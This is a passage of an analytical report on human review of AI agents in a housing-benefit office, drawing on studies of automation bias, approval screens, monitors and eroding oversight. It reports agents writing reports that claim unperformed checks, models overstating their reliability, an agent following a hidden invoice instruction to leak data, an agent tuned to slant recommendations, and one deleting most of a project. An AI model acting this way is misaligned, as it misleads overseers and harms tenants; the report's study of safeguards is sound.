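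Suppose the caseworker thinks a provisional award would be best for Mr Aydin, a refusal second best and a full award worst. The request offers only a full award or a refusal, so she refuses. She chooses freely between the two options, and her preferences don't change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options that the AI excluded.

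The report proposes three measures for tracking such changes: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also identifies an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A housing office whose decisions tenants can challenge in court is far from that state. The measures should work well for the first two mechanisms, since an office can list the signatures it requires. Agenda control is harder to detect, because an office that only counts signatures will find the same two people before and after the provisional award disappears from the screen.

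For questions with a fixed set of answers, the office can easily prevent this by having the benefit software, rather than the agent, list every outcome the rules allow for this kind of claim and mark the one the agent proposes. That doesn't work for open questions, such as what to ask an employer.

Colorado's unemployment-benefit office tested an AI tool that helps set this kind of open agenda. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that the tool suggests topics for follow-up, then drafts questions for the worker or employer. The official can add topics and edit or delete questions. Eight officials worked on historical claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Quality reviewers then compared their 788 drafts without knowing who or what had produced them.

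All eight officials found the tool useful, but it made no clear difference to the quality of their questions overall, and the average time per draft fell by only four seconds. However, two officials said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with its help. So a suggested agenda can broaden an investigation if the official would otherwise have overlooked something. But the trial measured the quality of questions, not of final decisions, and officials who can add their own topics have more control than a caseworker with two buttons.

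### Sixty approvals from thirty sound claims

An agent can steer a reviewer's decisions even if she reasons correctly about what it gives her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses which investigation to conduct. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and understands what the prosecutor is doing, yet she convicts 60 per cent.

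The same arithmetic applies to 100 benefit claims of which 30 are sound. The caseworker knows that 30 are sound but not which ones, and she approves any claim that is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. If the agent provides no information, each claim has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, so she approves none. If it discloses everything, she approves the 30 sound claims.

Now suppose the agent recommends the 30 sound claims along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A recommended claim is sound with probability

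30 / (30 + 30) = 50 per cent,

which just meets her standard. She approves all 60, and half of those approvals are wrong. She refuses the other 40 correctly. Her reasoning contains no mistake, even if she knows exactly how the agent picks its recommendations.

Under this arrangement, the caseworker decides 70 of the 100 claims correctly. She approves all 30 sound claims and refuses 40 of the 70 unsound ones. This is no more accurate than refusing every claim unread, which would also get 70 right.

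More generally, if a share *p* of claims is sound and she requires a probability of at least *t*, where *t* is larger than *p*, the largest share the agent can get approved is

*p* / *t*.

With *p* at 0.3 and *t* at 0.5, the agent can get 60 of every 100 claims approved. If the caseworker thinks a wrongful payment is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, her threshold rises to 75 per cent, and the agent can get only 40 approved, ten of them unsound. At a threshold of 90 per cent, it can get about 33 approved. A stricter caseworker therefore gets more accurate recommendations, if the agent adapts to her standard.

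Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge considers both kinds of error equally bad, so her threshold is 50 per cent. Robertson extends the example to a judge who considers wrongful convictions worse than wrongful acquittals, and finds that the prosecutor still benefits even if her aversion to wrongful convictions is extreme. But the prosecutor must not underestimate that aversion. For example, if the agent mixes in 30 unsound claims for a caseworker who must be 75 per cent sure that a claim is sound, she approves nothing.

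### What the arithmetic assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent and the caseworker start from the same belief, that 30 per cent of claims are sound.
- The agent has a reason to want approvals, whether or not the claims are sound.
- The agent follows a fixed rule about what to recommend and reports the result honestly. The caseworker knows the rule.
- She approves when the chance is exactly 50 per cent. If she refused in such cases, the agent would add only 29 unsound claims and get 59 approvals.
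- She learns nothing about individual claims from anyone else.

Assuming that the sender will follow a fixed rule is a strong assumption when the sender is a person. Kamenica (2019) notes that the model gives the sender more power to commit to a rule than other models of communication do. A prosecutor might be tempted to break his own rule once he sees the evidence. The assumption fits software better because an office can test how an agent selects claims, although the supplier may change the selection with the next update.

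However, caseworkers are unlikely to know the rule. If the agent recommends all 100 claims, a caseworker who trusts every recommendation will approve them all, and 70 of those approvals will be wrong. An agent can get at most 60 approvals from a caseworker who reasons correctly.

An AI agent can slant what caseworkers see if its supplier tuned it to raise the share of proposals they accept, even if it doesn't want approvals in the way a prosecutor wants convictions. An office might ask for this tuning because a high acceptance rate looks like a sign of quality.

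The figures change if the agent simply makes mistakes. Suppose it misjudges one in ten of both the sound and the unsound claims. It then recommends 27 of the 30 sound claims and 7 of the 70 unsound ones, so about 79 per cent of its recommendations are sound. The caseworker approves those 34 claims and gets 90 of the 100 right, with seven wrong approvals and three wrong refusals.

A more accurate model makes fewer unintended errors, but it doesn't help against an agent tuned for approvals, which could use its accuracy to add exactly as many unsound claims as the caseworker will tolerate. The office then has to change what the supplier rewards or give the caseworker information from another source. To look for the problem, it can have someone recheck a random sample of claims, including refusals. If nearly all the errors are wrongful approvals, the office should find out how the supplier tuned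 the agent. This pattern isn't proof, because an agent that learned mostly from approved claims might make the same errors without being tuned for approvals.

### Caseworkers with a wrong suggestion

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge makes no reasoning errors. Real reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it omits.

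*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong advice affects people whose work is close to a housing caseworker's. Between May and July 2025, the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food benefits but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right between 53 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the participant.

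The suggestions helped on average. Caseworkers without them got 49 per cent of the questions right, and those with them got about 70 per cent. To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two thirds, though only four of the 35 questions were easy. Many caseworkers seem to have given up correct answers they would have reached on their own.

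Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical would probably not solve this. Those with a perfect chatbot still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right, because they rejected good advice too. Participants' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They needed a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they had very little to go on because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Gosciak and colleagues are now exploring whether citations would help. Over a third of the participants also failed a demanding attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers face many competing demands on their attention at work too.

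Current models can still give wrong advice on benefit rules. The leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77 per cent on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of 459 questions about American food benefits.

### What agents report about their own work

A caseworker who can't judge a recommendation directly may rely instead on the agent's account of the steps it took to reach it. If the agent reports that it checked the register and compared the payslips, the recommendation looks safer.

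*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such accounts with the record of what agents did in 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The software around an agent logs each tool call automatically, while the agent writes its own final report. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since half the sessions had 59 or more actions and a typical report made four claims. But reports were only slightly less complete in sessions whose code a developer later had to change, so an incomplete report gave little warning of trouble.

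When an agent had done what it planned, its report matched the log, but the further its work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. Suppose the housing agent plans to check Mr Aydin's wages against the income register, finds the register offline and uses his payslips. If it behaves like these coding agents, it might still write that it checked the register. The comparison was coarse, because it sorted every action into one of six types, and nobody has shown the same pattern in benefit work.

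Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 individual claims by hand and found support in the log for only 36. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so it doesn't show how often agents' claims are unsupported in general. It does show a problem with having another AI model do the checking, because the model they used accepted 66 of the same 99 claims.

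Asking an agent whether it is reliable doesn't help much either. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models, ten times each, how they typically behave. In 96.4 per cent of the answers, the models claimed to admit their mistakes openly, but in their actual work they were observed doing so in 22.9 per cent of the cases where it applied. They also described their work as complete and usable in 97.9 per cent of answers, while the observed rate was 57 per cent. An office that wants to know whether a summary is complete should therefore not ask the agent that wrote it.

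### Four approval screens

An office can change what the reviewer sees without changing the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests four designs for the screen where a person approves an agent's next action.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to check a set of supplier invoices against each other and report to an outside auditor. The user has said that the auditor may receive only the totals. A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying and the user's restriction.

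The same thing could happen to Ms Keller, who stayed in a refuge with a secret address. The agent asks to send her new landlord a confirmation of benefit with an annex. The landlord is an approved recipient, but the annex, which the agent made from an old case file, includes her address history.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each screen to a different group of 20. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in all, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

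| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The exact inputs to the tool as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The user's original restriction and all earlier events as well, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
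| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points from the first screen to the third. The consequence screen quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact transfer, and stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. It added no facts, but reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with it, compared with 39 of 120 with the log.

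That last step may have had no effect. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 on each screen.

Reviewers also turned down more legitimate requests as they saw more information. Their approval rate for these requests fell from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent, which would matter in an office where violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the study's rates held, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals and block about 58 more legitimate requests. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, since people who rarely see a violation behave differently from volunteers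 who see one in every second request. An office could also review blocked requests again instead of treating them as finally refused.

### Showing the action itself

The consequence screen takes its statement from a separate program, the monitor, rather than from the agent's own account. The monitor records the agent's calls and tracks which files came from which data, much as information-flow labels do. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations. When they also let it block actions, one of the two test agents carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

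The researchers warn that a summary of this kind is something else reviewers have to trust. If the monitor confidently reports a wrong consequence, reviewers may accept it and make the mistake the screen is meant to prevent. The researchers didn't test this and want a follow-up study with deliberately wrong summaries. Missing records can also cause a monitor to make mistakes. When the researchers withheld part of the event log, detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Their design therefore has a separate verdict for missing evidence, so that a gap in the records isn't treated as a clean result.

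In the housing office, the screen should take the amount, account, recipient and attachments from the call that the gate will execute. If any of them changes after the caseworker has approved, the approval should lapse. The software should write lines such as "income register queried at 10:42" from its own log, so that they can't appear unless the query took place.

This deals well with false statements about what the agent did or is about to do. It doesn't help in Elif's case, because a screen can accurately show that the office is about to pay €290 to the right account for a household of one when it should have been two.

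### A route to the evidence that bypasses the agent

The caseworker needs the file to decide about Elif. Often the agent attaches a source to every statement. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built this way to document what had come of the work of ten medical researchers supported by a university. Two members of staff opened the source of each of its 507 findings before accepting, editing or rejecting the finding. Both kept 81.7 per cent of the findings. Each took a median of 14 minutes per researcher to do the review, compared with an estimated 15 hours to compile a record by hand.

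The links made weak findings easy to spot. Of the 93 findings that at least one reviewer rejected, 33 had a poor source, eight had none and four had a broken or mismatched link. Reviewers rejected others as a matter of judgment, for example because the researcher's part in a project was too small. They agreed only moderately about what to reject, so reviewers who can open the same source may still decide differently.

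Links are much less useful against omissions, because they lead only to what the agent cited. The staff could add findings that the agent had missed, but they had to spot them on their own first. A benefit office, however, knows which documents are in a claim file, so its software can list them all and mark the ones the agent cited. If Mr Aydin's file holds nine documents and the proposal cites five, the caseworker can see that four were not cited, including the employer's letter.

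She also needs to be able to open them herself in the benefit system. If she has to ask the agent what the letter contains, she gets another summary. A second agent that reads the same material isn't an independent source either. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the error often survived when another model reviewed the same posts along with the first models' conclusions.

If opening the file adds five minutes to each of 30 claims a day, the office loses two and a half hours of a caseworker's day, which may be much of the time the agent saved. The office could reasonably require a full reading only for refusals, claims with an open question about the household, and a random tenth of the rest. Without the random tenth, the agent would influence which claims get a full reading through the questions it lists as open.

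### Judging before seeing the proposal

The caseworker could also record her own answer before she sees the agent's. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says he sets out his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Ji mentions a related family of designs called cognitive forcing functions, which try to make people think about a question instead of accepting the machine's answer.

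In the housing office, the caseworker would first read Mr Aydin's own description of where Elif lives and enter whether Elif counts as a member of the household. The agent's answer would appear only after that. Hiding only the agent's recommendation and showing its summary first would remove most of the benefit, because the summary may already describe Elif as having moved out.

None of the studies above tested this arrangement, but the Los Angeles results suggest where it might help. Compared with working alone, caseworkers' accuracy fell most when they saw a wrong suggestion on a question they could have answered. If they had already recorded an answer, they would at least notice when they were about to abandon it. Correct suggestions greatly improved their accuracy on hard questions, so the office shouldn't expect them to stick to their first answer.

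Recording both answers also lets the office check whether a caseworker defers too much to the agent. Suppose she disagrees with the agent on 40 claims and changes her answer to match it on 36. She may have used good judgment or simply deferred. The office can have a colleague who has seen neither answer decide the same 36 claims. If the colleague reaches the agent's answer on 33 of them, the caseworker was probably right to change her mind, but if the colleague does so on only 15, she is deferring too much.

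The drawback is that she does part of the work twice, and over time she may start entering careless first answers. It therefore makes sense to ask for a first judgment only on questions that need one, such as who belongs to the household, and not on the sum of three payslips. For the rest, the office could borrow from the Colorado trial and have each caseworker handle a few claims a month without the agent, to find out how her decisions differ when she hasn't seen a proposal.

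### Human assistants have always filtered

Managers depended on other people's summaries long before AI, and March and Simon were writing about human organisations. A caseworker with a human assistant would also read a selection of the facts, and the assistant's opinions about students who come home at weekends might affect that selection. So an agent's filtering of what she sees is not a reason to avoid using one, and the agent may well leave out less than a tired assistant would.

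An office that replaces its assistants with one agent loses some of its ways of discovering mistakes. Suppose ten assistants each prepare 100 claims a month, and one of them wrongly believes that students never count as members of a household. Her belief affects only her own claims, and sooner or later someone will notice that similar families are getting different awards. If a single agent prepares all 1,000 claims with the same error, similar families get the same wrong award, so comparing their awards won't reveal the mistake.

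A manager also learns which of her assistants exaggerate, and she can ask an assistant what he left out. He might lie, but he would risk his reputation and his job. If she asks the agent, she gets more text from the same model, and models' descriptions of their own habits are a poor guide to what they do.

In other respects an agent is easier to check than a person. The office can log every document the agent opens, which nobody could do with a human assistant reading a paper file. The office can also give the agent the same claim twice, once with the employer's letter and once without, and see whether the proposal changes, whereas a human assistant would remember the first version.

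## How small gains in convenience weaken review

An office can build a good approval screen, give the caseworker independent access to the file, and still lose most of the benefit within a couple of years, even if nobody abolishes the review. The caseworker learns which documents rarely matter and stops opening them. Her manager lets her approve routine claims in batches, and the supplier adds a "don't ask again" button. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they leave her approving 400 claims a day and checking hardly any of them.

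The argument that this is likely, and not merely possible, has four premises:

1. Each shortcut saves time that someone can see.
2. Its cost is rare, and it falls on somebody else or appears much later.
3. Nobody has the job of adding the shortcuts up.
4. Skills and staffing adjust to the faster pace, so going back becomes expensive.

If all four hold, review can become weaker than anyone in the office would have chosen, leaving the agent in practice deciding questions that nobody put in its D.

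Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check replace manual approvals in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Some of that difference may arise because the busiest developers are the most likely to switch the check on.

Weak review harms different people in different kinds of work. A developer who approves a bad command often loses her own files, which gives her a reason to be careful. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal of housing benefit harms a tenant and may never hear about it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the lack of review harmed welfare recipients.

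No study cited here tests the claim that nobody keeps track of the shortcuts as a whole. The claim is about how organisations assign jobs, and an office can test it by asking who could list all the shortcuts now in use. There is some evidence on loss of skill and very little on staffing.

### A better agent and a worse result

Suppose the caseworker has 400 minutes a day for review. At first she spends four minutes on each claim and handles 100. The agent gets 5 per cent of them wrong and she catches 80 per cent of those errors, so one of the five wrong decisions gets through each day.

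Later the agent gets only 2 per cent wrong, and she spends one minute on each of 400 claims. That makes eight errors, of which she catches 20 per cent, so an average of 6.4 a day get through. If *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors she catches, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*).

The rate of errors that get past review has risen from 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent to 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6 per cent, although the agent now makes fewer than half as many errors per claim.

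She could have relaxed her checking a good deal without raising the rate of wrong decisions. To keep the rate at 1 per cent she needs 0.02 × (1 − *c*) = 0.01, where *c* is the share of errors she catches, so she has to catch half of them instead of 80 per cent. Four wrong decisions a day would get through instead of one, because the office handles four times as many claims, but no tenant would face a higher risk than before.

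The table shows one way she might get from four minutes to one, with invented figures for the steps in between.

| How she reviews | Minutes per claim | Claims a day | Agent's error rate | Errors she catches | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole file | 4 | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Skips the lease if the rent is unchanged | 3 | 133 | 4% | 75% | 1.0% |
| Reads the agent's summary of the payslips | 2 | 200 | 3% | 60% | 1.2% |
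| Approves from the proposal alone | 1 | 400 | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

Skipping the lease does no harm because the agent's improvement makes up for it. Relying on the summary adds one wrong decision in every 500 claims, which nobody in the office would notice. Approving from the proposal alone causes most of the harm, but by then the first two shortcuts seem to have worked and the agent is performing better than it ever has.

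### How closely people read approval requests

Anthropic measured a catch rate below 20 per cent in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

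The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Anthropic had a product decision to justify, since its automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands and it was about to make that check the default. Still, low stakes do not easily explain the fall during a session, because the stakes were the same at the start. The fall is better evidence of fatigue than the 97 per cent of requests that Claude Code users approve in ordinary work, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

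Some developers also say their own review has weakened. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver something, didn't plan to read any of the generated code. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

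For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that would allow this. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it; some reports fell into both groups. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

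Public reports can't show how often automatic approval does harm, because people don't report the sessions in which it only saved time. Weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to more reports (218) than poor review did, and the model's behaviour contributed to 168. But the reports do include clear cases in which a shortcut later led to harm. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

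### Settling questions in advance

People who tire of answering the same question could answer it once, as a standing rule. In Yan's August 2026 study, 113 people supervised a simulated day of errands. The study compared standing rules with asking people about every action and with letting a model approve the routine ones. People in the rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

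The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved case by case (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan registered these comparisons before collecting the data. Late in recruitment, the study added people only to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among those recruited earlier.

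The explanation for the gap comes from exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence. Because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", most decisions came back to the participants. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The rules group approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people asked about every action. But the rules group saw only the actions its own rules had sent back, so the study cannot show that setting rules made people more lenient.

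Two other exploratory findings are more useful to an office. Nothing in the day's task required reading private information, so "never" would have blocked every such read without hindering the work, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". People also approved 24 of 56 later requests for actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the person is busier, though it may feel cautious.

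The rules didn't clearly save time either. They cut requests from 18 to about 11, but total time fell only from 142 to 129 seconds once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. That difference could easily be due to chance. A longer day might have favoured the rules. The day was also a simulation with nothing at stake, and the four categories were broad. A benefit office can write much narrower rules, such as "never change a bank account because of a letter". The head of benefits should write such rules for the whole office instead of leaving each caseworker to choose "ask".

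### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users may be reviewing differently, not simply less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared people at different stages of using Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

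Good developers probably do work like this, but the figures also fit a more ordinary explanation. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has little need to interrupt it. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each step.

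Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In 17 per cent of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the rise, as a sign that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic's figures do not include the share of harmful actions stopped by users who monitor the agent, which an office would most need to know.

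Monitoring also suits software better than benefits work, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works, while a caseworker has no such test for a decision about a household. Anthropic accepts that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. In the housing office, monitoring could catch errors in payments held until six o'clock, but it can't stop a refusal letter that has already gone out.

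### Permissions that widen

Shortcuts in review often leave an agent with lasting permission to act. Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval request from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for a script that changes one word in one file. One option let the user approve the script and tell Codex not to ask again about the command it uses to edit files in place. Choosing that option after reviewing a single edit also approves later edits that nobody has seen.

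Standing permissions accumulate. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for some kind of system command, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions let the agent run a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic's automated mode now suspends the broadest ones while it is running.

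Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, for example that messages to one particular recipient no longer need approval. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as a preference. Asking for confirmation does not fully solve this problem, because a tired user may confirm the rule too. It would be safer to propose such a rule only to users who have recently refused bad requests.

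An agent's reach also grows when an organisation connects it to more systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its core systems, including customer records, support requests and a data warehouse. Maintaining lists of approved commands by hand had become tedious, and most of the platform engineering manager's colleagues now use automatic approval in every session. Garner chose this openly, and the automated check still applies. But a less careful organisation could add one connection at a time without reviewing the agent's combined access.

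New connections matter partly because an agent can combine a new tool with the ones it already has. Reading the income register may be safe, and so may sending email, but an agent that can do both can send a tenant's wages to a stranger. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four tools make six pairs and ten make 45. Someone who approves only the tenth tool has nine new pairs to consider.

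A new connection can change what an old permission does. Suppose the housing agent may save notes in the case file without review because only caseworkers see them. Then the city connects the case file to a website where tenants can follow their claims, and every note becomes a message to a tenant. The agent's permission looks the same as before, but the office never decided to let it write to tenants without review. The manager who owns A should retest the agent's existing permissions after each new connection, including connections made for other reasons.

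### Skills and staff

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. It compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

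A drop of six percentage points within a few months is worrying in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. However, the researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have differed in ways the analysis missed, or the doctors may have been busier. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from judging a household.

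A caseworker who reads the agent's summaries for two years will get little practice at noticing an odd payslip, and new colleagues may never learn how. Handling a few claims a month without the agent keeps caseworkers in practice, although it uses up some of the time saved.

Staffing makes the change harder to reverse. Reviewing 400 claims at four minutes each takes 1,600 minutes, a full day's review for four caseworkers. If the city has moved three of them elsewhere, a manager who discovers the higher error rate can't restore careful review by telling the remaining caseworker to slow down, because that caseworker would finish 100 claims and leave 300 waiting. The manager must request three salaries, and may have to train the new people for months, to prevent errors the city never budgeted for. None of the studies of agents here followed an organisation through such a reversal, so this premise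 rests on arithmetic and ordinary experience of public budgets.

### When less review is right

Review costs money and makes tenants wait, so less review is often the right choice. Four caseworkers at the old pace would miss 1.6 of the improved agent's eight errors, while the one caseworker at the new pace misses 6.4. The shortcuts save 1,200 minutes a day and let through 4.8 more errors, or one for every 250 minutes saved. A city should not spend four hours of a caseworker's time to correct an award that is €5 too low, but it probably should to prevent a wrongful refusal just before an eviction.

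That suggests spending the time unevenly. Suppose a rule picks out 100 of the 400 claims, such as refusals and claims from self-employed tenants, and these contain six of the eight errors. The caseworker spends three minutes on each and catches 70 per cent of the errors. She gives the other 300 claims 20 seconds each and catches nothing. The errors that get through are

6 × 0.3 + 2 = 3.8,

or 0.95 per cent of claims. She has used the same 400 minutes and done slightly better than the original 1 per cent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they already give extra attention to requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges. The office's version would need a written rule, so that the choice of claims doesn't change with the caseworker's mood or workload.

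Software can take over some checks completely. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment was far better than the testers at blocking dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version did less well on real cases, letting through 17 per cent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than an employee intended. It also says the check is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. Such software could stop the housing agent from deleting case files, but it couldn't decide who belongs to a household.

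Making actions reversible also reduces the need for approvals. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can judge the combined result once, at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked fewer questions. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. The file system still asks the user before it reveals sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

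### Utah's stated rule

Utah has tried to loosen review deliberately. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. Until the system has treated 100 patients, a physician reviews every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician checks at least a tenth of them once a month. Unplanned drift differs because nobody compares the time saved with the errors let through.

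The arrangement schedules the review and also narrows A. The system can choose from only eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that it may not treat severe acne or pregnant patients. Nolla must report harm to patients within 24 hours, and must also report how often its AI agrees with the reviewing doctors. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the head of the state's AI policy office saying that the company also submits monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, so someone is responsible for noticing what happens as review shrinks.

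The numbers are harder to defend. If the error rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors among the first 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 per cent, and finding none among 500 is compatible with a rate of about 0.6 per cent. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 500. That may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it wouldn't be for every drug.

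In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions under different review thresholds. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, so a longer period of close review makes sense, but the increase is modest for such a large difference in risk.

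The consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design in May 2026, before the acne pilot began. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that physician review of an initial group creates a path to review that is "episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, but continuous review can exist on paper while nobody reads the files, as with Cigna's bulk denials. An occasional check by a doctor who opens the file may well catch more.

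A stronger criticism is that reaching the hundredth patient shows only how much the system has been used. A safer rule would also require good results and signed approval before loosening review. Utah requires something like this in two other new pilots, for refilling medicines and for pelvic floor therapy, where the companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The reported rate of agreement with doctors is useful evidence for such a decision, but automation bias can inflate it if the doctors see the AI's choice first.

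### Measuring whether review still works

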